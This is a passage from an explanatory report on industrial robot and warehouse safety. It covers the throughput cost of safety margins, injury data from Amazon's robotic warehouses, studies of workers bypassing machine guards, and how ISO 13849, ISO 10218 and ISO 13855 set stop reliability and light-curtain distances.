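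The aftermath of the fire gives some indication of how much safety measures reduced throughput. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) reported that the company had chosen to introduce "temporary additional safety measures" at Erith and expected full capacity to return only by the end of November. It estimated the loss at around 300,000 orders, or £35 million in revenue, by late August. That figure includes orders cancelled in the week after the fire, so the share due to the extra precautions is unknown. The company also did not say what the precautions were. Slower robots or larger gaps would suggest that Ocado thought the old margins were too small, but the precautions may equally have been fire patrols.

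### What safety margins cost

The most direct remedy is to turn each margin into a limit that the optimiser must satisfy. *A Little More, a Lot Better* suggests looking for the shortest path that keeps a set distance from every obstacle. This often adds little to the path's length. If the edge of a post just touches the middle of a straight 1-metre path, passing it at a distance of 10 centimetres, along two straight segments, makes the path 2% longer. A distance of 20 centimetres makes it 8% longer. In a narrow passage, there may be no path that satisfies the limit, so the robot has to take another route, which may be much longer.

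Engineers can instead add a penalty for being close to obstacles. The planner in *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) scores each short piece of a path by adding its length to a penalty, which is 1 divided by the smaller of the clearances at its two ends. Halving the clearance doubles the penalty, which grows without bound as the robot approaches contact. Such a planner will not graze an obstacle, but it can still pass close to one if the detour around it is long enough, so engineers may want to set a minimum distance as well.

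Gentler motion can be only slightly slower. Wang and colleagues computed the fastest motion along 100 random paths for a simulated seven-joint arm, first without and then with a limit on jerk. The limit raised the average travel time by about 1.2%. They also minimized the sum of travel time and a penalty for acceleration. The fastest motion scored 58.2 on this measure, with 30.4 from time and 27.8 from the penalty. The best motion scored 46.2. Since no motion can take less than 30.4, its penalty was at most 15.8, which is at least 43% lower, but the arm took longer over each path. The 2018 planner mentioned above offers a similar choice through an adjustable setting that ranges from steady cruising to the fastest possible motion.

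Predictable paths have a drawback too, because an arm that must keep its tool on a straight line has to slow down whenever one joint reaches its speed limit. In an example from *Industrial robot motion types*, a tutorial by the training site SolisPLC, the tool slows by roughly 40%, to 1.2 metres per second. A programmer might accept the slower speed near a gate and use point-to-point moves elsewhere in the cell.

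A slower move reduces output only if the rest of the line has to wait for the arm. Suppose the palletising arm makes two 1-metre moves for every box and needs 5.0 seconds per box in total. Slowing both moves from 0.8 to 1.0 second raises this to 5.4 seconds. If boxes arrive every 6 seconds, the arm spends less time waiting and output stays the same. An optimiser that minimises the time of each move separately will still choose the faster motion, even though the arm then has to wait longer for the next box. If boxes arrive every 5 seconds, the slower moves cut output from 720 to 667 boxes an hour, about 7%, and someone has to decide whether the added safety margin is worth the loss.

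## What does production pressure do to workers and to safeguards?

When a machine runs faster, the people around it usually have to work faster too. If a palletising arm takes a box every 5 seconds instead of every 6, workers upstream have to pack a fifth more boxes an hour, and each minute lost to a jam means more lost output. A target that counts only throughput can therefore lead to back and shoulder strain injuries in workers whom no robot touches. It also gives workers and managers a reason to disable the devices that keep people away from moving machinery. Most of the evidence on strain comes from Amazon's warehouses, and most of that on disabled safeguards from German accident insurers.

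### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers called pickers walk between shelves to collect customers' orders. In a robotic one, they stand at a workstation while low, wheeled robots bring the shelves to them. This saves miles of walking a day but also removes the pause between one item and the next. According to Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation by a US non-profit newsroom, Amazon had expected pickers to handle about 100 items an hour. At robotic sites it expected up to 400, or one every nine seconds.

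*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) analysed yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries than traditional ones. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, defines a severe injury as one that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone. A non-severe injury, such as a strained wrist, may put the worker on lighter duties but requires no days off. Robots taking over heavy lifting and long walks could explain the drop in severe injuries.

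Whether robotic sites had more injuries overall depends on the share of injuries that were severe at traditional sites. If a traditional warehouse had 100 injuries a year, 40 of them severe, the two percentages would imply 24 severe and 106 non-severe injuries at a robotic one, a total of 130. The total would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the original 100. A company that tracked only missed workdays would see a large improvement in either case.

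Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to faster work. In one test, they found that during busy periods such as Black Friday, sprains and strains rose more, relative to other injuries such as cuts and fractures, at robotic warehouses than at traditional ones. If robotic warehouses had only been recording injuries more diligently, cuts should have risen too, and in quiet weeks as well as busy ones.

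But busy periods also bring longer shifts and new staff. In June 2019, an internal Amazon report that Reveal obtained attributed a rise in injuries before Prime Day, the company's summer sale, to mandatory overtime and the arrival of 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers at each robotic site in one region. These effects are hard to separate from the effect of pace.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting", but some reported pick rates two to three times as high as at traditional sites. Some burned out from the repetition. People who post about their jobs may not be typical, though their figures roughly match the quotas Reveal reported.

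### Why Reveal counted more serious injuries

Reveal's reporters obtained weekly injury data for 2016 to 2019 from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Their main finding was that, among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at sites with robots than at sites without. This looks like the opposite of a 40% fall. Anway, a law student writing on a labour blog, reports that a union coalition found a similar gap for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, over 54% more than at the others.

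Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal counted every injury that led to days off or job restrictions, so a strained shoulder that puts someone on light duty is serious in its figures but non-severe in those of Burtch and colleagues. Both findings can be true of the same buildings, because a robotic warehouse can have fewer severe injuries, many more non-severe ones, and a higher total.

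In 2019 Amazon also introduced a programme called "temporary light duty", under which injured workers who could no longer do their warehouse jobs did other work, such as tagging photos on a computer. A safety director wrote that it could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. Lost-time injuries did fall that year, but Reveal found that injuries requiring a job restriction rose by as much. If robotic sites used the programme more than traditional ones, part of the 40% fall reflects reassignment rather than safer work. Reassignment can't explain the whole fall, because the programme started only in the fourth of the five years that Burtch and colleagues studied.

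Reveal compared warehouses that ship similar goods, which avoided one obvious source of error. But the robotic sites may also have been newer, with less experienced staff, and a simple comparison of rates can't separate the effects of such differences from the effect of the robots.

The best-known example of tracking one site over time is weaker evidence about the effect of robots than it appears. An earlier Reveal investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, reported that the serious injury rate at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, rose from 2.9 per 100 workers in 2015 to 11.3 in 2018. But Amazon had introduced robots there in 2014, so the 2015 figure doesn't show the injury rate without them. Part of the rise may also reflect fuller recording of injuries, which the company began in 2016 after OSHA cited it for failing to record dozens at a warehouse in New Jersey.

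Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* reported that Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time Amazon grants had inflated the numbers. Generous recovery time could explain why Amazon's injury rates are higher than other companies', but it could explain why robotic warehouses have higher rates than Amazon's other warehouses only if the robotic ones gave workers more recovery time.

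Amazon has since claimed the opposite, saying that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both lost-time injuries and recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) than its other sites. It gave no figures and did not say whether it had compared warehouses with similar goods. Some sites without robots store large items, so the lifting there is probably heavier. Still, the claim covers a later year than the studies, and the gap may have narrowed or reversed by then.

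Studies of manufacturing have found fewer injuries where companies installed more robots, though Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*, a review of research on robots and health, calls the relationship complex and little studied. One plausible reason for the contrast with Amazon's warehouses is that a robot that welds or loads a press takes over the whole hazardous job, whereas Amazon's mobile robots took over the walking and left people to do the picking. GAO's *Worker Safety and Health*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, concluded that technology that raises productivity may improve safety but also have unintended consequences for it.

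### What happened when Amazon eased the pace

During the pandemic in 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed requirements and gave them more time off, according to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under Bernie Sanders. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concerns about productivity and on-time delivery, and then told the team to look for ways to raise productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later, the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed slower work in the jobs it had studied, but Amazon rejected that as well.

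In 2021, another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. It also devised a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it. The committee says pickers still regularly exceed it.

Amazon calls the Senate report selective and outdated. Its own economists judged Soteria's methods flawed, and the pandemic was a poor time to test the effect of discipline rules, since staffing and orders changed too. A second internal team suggested that the injuries came from workers' "frailty" instead. On Elderwand, the company says it piloted forced breaks and found them ineffective. But that is weak evidence against a limit on repetitions, since people may have worked faster between breaks.

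Amazon also points to a court case in Washington State. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out citations against the company, ruling that the state regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision survived an appeal, but it does not show that the pace was safe.

Amazon's broadest argument is that deliveries have become faster while injuries have declined. From 2019 to 2023, its recordable injury rate in the US fell by 28% and its lost-time rate by 75%. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) relays more recent global figures, which show falls of 43% and 70% since 2019. However, Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast a picker has to work. The two US percentages are also consistent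 with the pattern that Burtch and colleagues found. If half of the recordable injuries in 2019 involved lost time, the rate of injuries without lost time must have risen by 19%.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, objected that the Senate report relies mainly on interviews with workers. Committee staff interviewed 135 people, who volunteered their stories and so aren't a representative sample of a workforce of more than 800,000. This limitation matters less for the findings on Soteria and Elderwand, which draw on internal documents, although the committee had only some of them. Both sides agree that the Soteria team reported a link between pace and injuries and that Amazon did not act on it.

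### How often do people disable safeguards?

The Korean accident study discussed earlier traced much of the unsafe behaviour around robots to haste and tight deadlines. The same pressures affect safeguards, because someone trying to meet a target sees a gate interlock that keeps stopping the cell as a fault in the machine.

The German accident insurers carried out the first large study of how often people disable protective devices. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about a thousand workplace safety experts and examined around 200 affected machines in detail. The experts estimated that people had disabled safeguards, permanently or at times, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, the insurers' federation.

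Later accounts have changed the meaning of this number. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) describes the result as over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines, and the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION also applies the 37% to protective elements. But the share of machines affected can differ from the share of safeguards disabled. If every machine in a workshop has three guards and someone has disabled one on each, all the machines are affected but only a third of the guards.

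The insurers' institute repeated the survey between 2019 and 2022 with 840 company safety specialists. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a notice from a French body that follows workplace risks, reports more than a quarter of machines affected and about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. The fall from 37% may not be real, because the two surveys questioned different groups and the second covered all industries. Both also collected opinions. Workers may hide a disabled guard from the safety specialist, and the specialist may remember the worst workshops best, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

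Inspections avoid these problems. Parker reported on inspections of 221 small US metalworking businesses, where safeguards were frequently absent or inadequate. But an inspector who finds an unguarded machine often can't tell whether somebody removed the guard or the machine never had one.

The figures on resulting injuries are weaker still. One reason for the first German study was that 60% of accidents on stationary machinery between 1998 and 2004, over 400,000 in all, happened on machines that were apparently in working order. Tampering might have caused some of them, but some might have been maintenance accidents like those described earlier.

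### Why they do it

People usually disable safeguards to make the work easier or faster. Most of the affected machines in the first German study were recent models that carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules, so old equipment is not the main problem. In some cases the supplier had told customers how to get round the safeguards. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory studied computer-controlled machine tools and identified poor machine design as a major influence on whether operators defeat safeguards. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a report on that project, says that operators often thought the guards were impractical and got in the way of the job.

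Manufacturing AUTOMATION argues that employers, like workers, would not go along with disabling a safeguard unless there was something to gain. The specialists in the second German survey said that management mostly tolerated the practice, and EUROGIP notes a statistically significant link between this tolerance and accidents. Awkward equipment may partly explain the link, since workshops that have it will have more tampering for managers to tolerate.

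In the palletising cell, a worker with a quota or a supervisor with a truck waiting can have a strong incentive to disable the interlock. Suppose that boxes jam every 20 minutes, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift. When someone opens the gate, the arm stops and loses its place. Clearing the jam, leaving the cell, resetting it and waiting for the arm to return to its starting position take 3 minutes in total. With the interlock disabled, the job takes 30 seconds. Disabling it therefore saves an hour of production per shift, which is 600 boxes if one arrives every 6 seconds.

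### Designing away the incentive

Changing the equipment can reduce the time the safeguard adds. If the arm can hold its position and resume from there, so that the whole procedure takes 1 minute, the safeguard adds 12 minutes per shift instead of an hour. If a better conveyor also reduces the jams to four per shift, the safeguard adds only 2 minutes, and few people would take a risk to save that.

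ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, requires machine designers to consider why people might disable a safeguard. For each task in each operating mode, including cleaning and clearing jams, designers have to find out whether people can do the task with the safeguard working and what they would gain by disabling it, such as time, a better view or less effort. Where designers find a motive, they first try to remove it by changing the machine, and only then make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by mounting it out of reach or using a coded switch that responds only to the matching part on its own gate.

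The order matters because a tougher switch does not remove the reason for bypassing it. If technicians can diagnose a fault only by watching the arm move from close up, they will look for another way in when a coded switch is fitted. A special operating mode can solve this by letting the arm move slowly with the gate open while the technician holds an enabling switch like the one used for teaching. Sometimes a window or a camera is enough. Such measures suit checks like the one during which a worker died in 2018.

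Designers should speed up restarts by shortening steps that protect no one, such as the arm's slow return to its starting point. Part of the 3 minutes in the example is spent walking round to check that nobody is still inside, and a designer who cuts that time brings back the danger that killed the contractor at Ottogi.

According to DGUV, manufacturers and companies that use machines now both have a duty to prevent such incentives, but safety experts across all industries still report tampering. Two-thirds of the specialists in the second German survey thought a clear stand by management was particularly effective against tampering, including a policy of buying machines that people have little reason to tamper with.

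### Who set the target?

When a safeguard is disabled, somebody disabled it, somebody else usually knew, and a third person may have bought a machine that was nearly impossible to clear with the guard closed. "The system optimised throughput" is a poor description of these cases because it leaves out those people's decisions, although it fits the motion planner in the previous section.

It fits Amazon's warehouses somewhat better, because software measures each worker's rate, and the Senate committee found that automated systems also start disciplinary procedures against those who fall behind. Amazon says that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, adjusted for factors such as the season, and asks for only what the vast majority have shown they can do. Such a rule can raise the pace without anyone deciding to. If the target is the rate that 90% of workers reached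 last week, the slowest tenth either speed up or leave, so the rate that 90% reach goes up, and next week's target goes up with it. The rule doesn't account for physical strain, so the target would keep rising until people could go no faster. Whether Amazon's targets behave this way depends on how it calculates them and how strictly it enforces them.

Anway argues that the timers and penalties are management choices and that it is wrong to blame the technology. Reveal's reporters were told that production targets came down from corporate headquarters through regional managers to warehouse directors and supervisors. Managers also haven't handed everything over to software. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that when Amazon tried a new AI-powered scheduling system, it worked poorly and caused trouble with managers.

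Soteria is the hardest case to describe as an omission. If the committee's account is right, Amazon's leaders had an estimate of the injuries and decided that the lost productivity mattered more. That would be like including the risk in the palletiser's objective but giving it a small weight.

Managers can have the software take account of physical strain on workers. Amazon says its algorithms now direct people to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. It tested a similar idea in 2019 by blocking off the highest and lowest shelves. That pilot was meant only for off-peak periods, and Reveal found that five of the six warehouses involved suspended it in the run-up to Prime Day.

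## How is a robot made to stop reliably?

A gate interlock can fail even if nobody has disabled it. When someone opens the gate of the palletising cell, a switch has to register the opening, the safety controller has to react, and the arm has to stop, every time for perhaps 20 years. Engineers design such functions according to ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains how to apply it.

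Making a robot stop reliably starts with a precise description of the safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the current edition requires in this description, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart. For the palletiser, the description might require the arm to stop within 0.4 seconds when the gate opens in automatic mode, and to stay still until someone has closed the gate and pressed a reset button outside the cell.

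### How strict does the function have to be?

The risk assessment described earlier covers the severity of an injury, exposure to the hazard and the chance of escape. For each safety function, engineers choose one of two ratings for each factor, assuming the function is absent. The three ratings determine the required Performance Level (PL), from a to e.

| Injury | Exposure | Escape possible | Escape scarcely possible |
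|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally heals | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight, normally heals | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Permanent or fatal | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Permanent or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent or long if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the machine's operating time there. In the earlier example, a worker cleared a jam every 20 minutes and took about 30 seconds each time, or 2.5% of the time, so exposure is low. The arm can kill and moves too fast to dodge, so the gate function needs PL d. If the boxes jammed every 10 minutes, it would need PL e.

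DGUV explains that the question about the chance of escape gets the stricter answer if the danger arises too quickly, there is no room to move away, or people can hardly perceive the danger. In the 1984 death in Michigan, the steel pole left the operator no room, and his coworkers seem not to have recognised the danger behind the robot. Engineers also must not count on the control system to slow the machine while someone escapes, because the control system itself might fail.

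The method is coarse. It puts a lost finger and a death in the same class, while a jam every 14 minutes instead of every 16 can change the permitted failure rate tenfold. Engineers may lower the result by one level if the hazardous event is unlikely to occur. The current edition requires a written justification for this but no longer explains how to estimate the likelihood, so two competent engineers could reach different levels for the same gate.

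### What a Performance Level means

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it. If a faulty switch stops the arm for no reason, the plant loses production, but the failure does not count as dangerous.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
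| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

PL d thus allows an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous running. The calculation normally assumes that the equipment is used for only 20 years. At the worst rate PL d allows, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in 20 years is about 16%. At that rate, a company running 1,000 such cells around the clock could expect almost nine dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because the arm would also have to be moving towards someone before anyone noticed the fault.

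Engineers find the rate for a whole function by adding up the rates of its parts. Suppose that the gate switch contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and each of five drives in the cell 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 11.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is slightly too high for PL d. Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only the drives that can hurt a person in the area the gate gives access to. If there are two of those, the total falls to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the function reaches PL d with the same hardware. This is reasonable, since a drive at the far end of the cell can't crush someone at the gate, but the lower figure is valid only if people stay where the engineers assumed they would.

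The failure rates of components are estimates, and Hauke and colleagues say that nobody can determine them exactly. In 2026 ISO published a technical report with more precise formulas, based on models of how a control system goes from working to partly failed to failed. These formulas don't help much if the component failure rates are wrong.

### Two channels that check each other

If the arm's stop function relied on a single switch, wire and relay, one stuck relay would disable it. Engineers therefore usually build two channels. Two switches on the gate send separate signals to two processors, and each processor controls its own contactor, a heavy-duty relay in the supply to the motors. Either contactor can cut the power. Current has to flow through both channels for the arm to run, so a broken wire has the same effect as opening the gate.

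Suppose that one channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. By itself it would reach only PL a. Now suppose that someone opens the gate once a day, and that each opening reveals whether either channel has failed. To lose the function, one channel has to fail, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the other has to fail before the next opening, which is 12 hours away on average. The probability of that is 12λ, so the rate of losing both channels is

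2λ × 12λ = 24λ² = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is lower than even PL e requires. However, this assumes that the channels fail independently. If one failure in 50 has a cause that disables both, the function is lost at a rate of 10⁻⁵ ÷ 50 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from shared causes alone. That is PL d, and shared causes account for about 99% of the remaining risk.

A single voltage surge can disable two ordinary industrial controllers at once, as Hauke and colleagues point out. Running two copies of a program on one processor generally doesn't protect against hardware failures. Engineers guard against failures with a shared cause by using surge protection, separate cabling and diversity, which means using different technology in each channel so that both are less likely to contain the same mistake.

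The calculation also depends on finding the first failure quickly. The two processors compare their inputs, and if one gate switch signals "open" while the other signals "closed", they stop the arm and prevent a restart. Contactors need a separate check because a high current can weld their contacts shut. A small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, can't return to its resting position while they are stuck. The safety controller checks this contact before allowing the arm to restart.

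ISO 13849 sorts control systems into Categories by how they handle faults. Without tests, a single channel of ordinary components can reach PL b at most, and one made of components with a long record in safety applications can reach PL c. Automatic tests can raise a single channel to PL d, but they generally must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the safety function. In Category 3, a single fault never disables the safety function, though some faults may go undetected and accumulate. A Category 4 system must detect faults before they accumulate or keep working despite them, and it can reach PL e.

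A hydraulic valve that stays in one position for a long time can stick because fine dirt settles in the gap around its moving part. Hauke and colleagues therefore advise switching such valves regularly, for example at least every eight hours, and fitting a return spring much stronger than a clean valve would need.

Finally, the task program must not be able to override the safety program when both run on the same hardware. If the arm ran whenever either program permitted it, an error in the box-stacking software could keep the arm moving with the gate open. Programming tools can automatically check that the safety signal always takes priority.

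### Three ways of stopping

Standards distinguish three stop categories, which have nothing to do with the Categories of control systems.

- **Stop category 0** removes power from the motors at once. Brakes or friction then bring the arm to rest.
- **Stop category 1** uses the motors to slow the arm under control, and removes power once it is at rest or after a set time.
- **Stop category 2** also slows the arm under control but leaves the motors powered, so that they hold it in position. The safety controller monitors that it stays still.

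Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, but the arm may leave its path as it stops, and a jolt may shake a box loose from the gripper. Category 1 avoids much of this as long as the drives brake properly. If the power is cut only after a set time, a faulty drive that speeds up instead of braking could keep moving the arm until then. The safety controller can prevent this by monitoring the deceleration and cutting the power if the arm doesn't slow down enough.

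After a category 2 stop, the arm can resume from where it stopped, which makes restarts faster and gives workers less reason to bypass the gate. But the arm stays powered, and electronics must keep it still. According to Hauke and colleagues, an emergency stop therefore uses category 0 or 1. Removing power is not always enough, because a raised arm or pallet lift can sink under its own weight. Axes that can sink this way need mechanical brakes that engage when the power goes off.

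### What the 2025 robot standard changed

ISO 13849 covers all kinds of machines. Robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions. A new edition appeared in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new edition largely replaces the blanket rule with an annex that lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot cell and gives each a default level. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for the function that limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second, and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers can adopt the default or depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment, which means more paperwork. The default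 for the palletiser's gate is PL d however often the boxes jam, so a designer who adopts it could end up below the PL e that the earlier table gives for frequent jams.

The lower level for emergency stops allows up to three times as many dangerous failures as PL d. One argument for it is that people press the button only when other safeguards have not been enough, so the button will seldom fail when someone needs it. Hauke and colleagues point out, though, that people expect the button to work in those situations. Because the button is rarely used, a fault can also stay hidden for a long time unless somebody tests the button.

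The new edition also requires a "normal stop" function for occasions such as the end of a shift. It must stop the machine safely, for example without dropping the load, and is meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

Robots now fall into two classes. Class I covers arms too weak to pose a significant hazard by any reasonable judgement, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard specifies a test of the maximum force such an arm can exert. All other robots, the vast majority, belong to Class II. The class describes the arm without its tool or load.

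IBF Solutions also lists changes to restart interlocks, which keep a machine from starting again just because the reason for the stop has gone. The driverless forklift in the 2015 death apparently restarted this way. There are also new cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a speed limit or send a start command can defeat a safety function without touching the cell. A remote command can do the same by accident. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849 therefore requires designers to limit remote access so that it can't endanger someone unnoticed in the danger zone.

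In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) writes that the part of the standard on robots once required only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. Shea, who led the revision and works for a robot manufacturer, says the biggest change is that the new edition states requirements that careful readers could already infer from the old one. One of these is a safety factor for lifting, and she knew of no robot that had caused problems without it. The number of functions is therefore a poor measure of how much safer robots have become. ISO does not apply the new rules to robots made before publication, so they will not reach older equipment for some time.

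### Limits on joints, space and speed

Many of the required functions enforce limits while the arm is running. The safety controller can monitor the angle of each joint, the region the arm occupies and its speed, and stops the arm if any of these goes outside its set limit. Drives can also have limits on acceleration and torque. Engineers call a limit safety-rated when the function that enforces it has a proven Performance Level.

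These limits, like a fence, apply whether a taught program, a motion planner or a neural network commands the motion. An optimiser will often drive the robot to a limit, so engineers have to set limits that are safe to reach every day.

The arm keeps moving for some distance after it crosses a limit. If it moves at 2.5 metres per second and the safety controller needs 0.1 seconds to react, it covers 25 centimetres before braking begins. At a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, it covers another 31 centimetres while braking. The limit must therefore be 56 centimetres inside the boundary that the arm must not cross. At 1 metre per second, 15 centimetres is enough, so a lower speed limit near the fence lets engineers build a smaller cell.

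The reference point for the speed also matters. If an arm moves at 250 millimetres per second relative to its base, and the base moves along a rail at 200 in the same direction, the gripper approaches a bystander ahead of it at 450. Nelson Shea says manufacturers now have to explain how to apply the robot's speed and axis limits when an additional axis, such as a rail, moves the whole robot. She calls this a head-scratcher for them.

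A safety-rated position limit keeps the arm away from people only if they stay outside the region where the arm is allowed to move. The limit also has to allow for the load, because a wide box can extend beyond the fence while the gripper is still well inside it.

### How far away must a light curtain be?

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening. When something interrupts a beam, the safety controller triggers a protective stop. It has to be far enough from the arm that the arm is at rest before a person can reach it. ISO sets out the calculation in ISO 13855, last revised in 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

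S = (K × T) + D + Z.

S is the required distance in millimetres from the curtain to the nearest point the arm can reach while moving or coming to a stop. K is a person's approach speed, and T is the time from when a beam is interrupted until the arm is at rest. D allows for how far someone can reach past the curtain before it reacts, and Z covers extra uncertainties such as measurement errors.

The standard uses 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, engineers may recalculate with 1,600, as long as the result is still at least 500.

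If the palletiser's curtain and safety controller take 0.10 seconds to react, the arm takes another 0.25 seconds to brake from 2.5 metres per second, and the engineers add 0.05 seconds as a tolerance, T is 0.40 seconds. A walking person covers 640 millimetres in that time.

D depends on the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. If the beams are far apart, a hand can pass between them, and the curtain reacts only when the thicker part of the arm arrives. For a detection size d between 40 and 55 millimetres, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives

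D = 12 × (d − 40) + 208.

With d = 50, D is 328 millimetres. If no extra allowance is needed, the curtain has to be 640 + 328 = 968 millimetres from the arm's reach.

With a detection size of 70 millimetres, a person's whole arm could pass through before the curtain reacted. D rises to 850 millimetres and the distance to 1,490 millimetres, so a cheaper curtain could take up an extra half metre of floor space. Limiting the robot's top speed to 2.0 metres per second has a smaller effect, cutting the braking time to 0.20 seconds and the distance to 888 millimetres.

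When engineers measure a machine's stopping time, they use the longest of ten measurements. Wear can later lengthen the stopping time. If worn brakes add 0.1 seconds, the light curtain should be 16 centimetres farther from the machine than where it was installed. Someone has to repeat the measurement to detect the change.

### How well do the distances hold up?

The approach speeds come partly from old studies of people feeding machines such as presses. DGUV's researchers checked these speeds with 20 people who did assembly work beside a virtual robot. The measurements confirmed both speeds, although the group was small and nobody faced a real robot. Participants differed widely in how often they strayed into the invisible detection zone. DGUV reports that some operators keep well away from such zones, while others accept triggering them if it hardly affects their output.

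A correctly calculated distance doesn't protect people who can get round the beams. The 2010 edition allowed a gap of up to 300 millimetres beneath the lowest beam. In a test with 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, 41 could crawl under a detection zone at that height. Only one could at 200 millimetres, which is now the usual maximum where a device detects only whole bodies. According to a safety consultant interviewed in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), the revision also drew on accident data. The revision rules out barriers with only two beams because people can climb between them.

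The ISO safety distances do not account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.40 seconds that the palletiser needs to stop, and would reach the arm while it was still moving. The distances also do not protect against objects that the machine throws out or that fall, such as a box that slips from the gripper at full speed.

### Where a reliable stop did not help

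A light curtain or gate switch detects a person entering, but not a person who is already inside. Even a gate function with PL e would not have prevented the restart at Ottogi, where one worker was still in the cell. ISO requires additional measures wherever a whole person can get behind a safeguard. One is to place the reset button where nobody can reach it from inside, and the 2024 edition gives a way to calculate how far away it must be. ISO 13849 also requires the controller to respond to a change in the button's signal, so that a button someone has taped down won't restart the machine. Neither measure would have helped at Ottogi, because a colleague outside pressed the button deliberately. A sensor that detected people inside the cell could have blocked the reset.

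Other people died because they entered by a route that had no safety function, such as the soft drink palletiser's opening, which had no interlock. Engineers can calculate a Performance Level only for safety functions they have thought of, and a high level for the gates would not have protected anyone at the opening.

None of the detailed accounts of deaths discussed earlier cites the electronics graded by Performance Levels as a cause. This may be because the method works, but investigators may not have examined the safety controllers closely, and some of the machines were older than the current rules. The cases suggest that detecting people inside the cell is more likely to improve safety further than upgrading a gate from PL d to PL e.

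Stopping the arm can leave someone in danger, as when the stalled robot in Michigan kept pressing the operator against the pole. Hauke and colleagues describe a paper-cutting machine in which springs lift the blade and the clamp to free a trapped person. A robot cell also needs a way to free someone, such as brakes that can be released by hand without letting the arm drop. Some industrial processes have no safe resting state, and a later section covers controllers for them.

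## How close to a person may a moving machine come?

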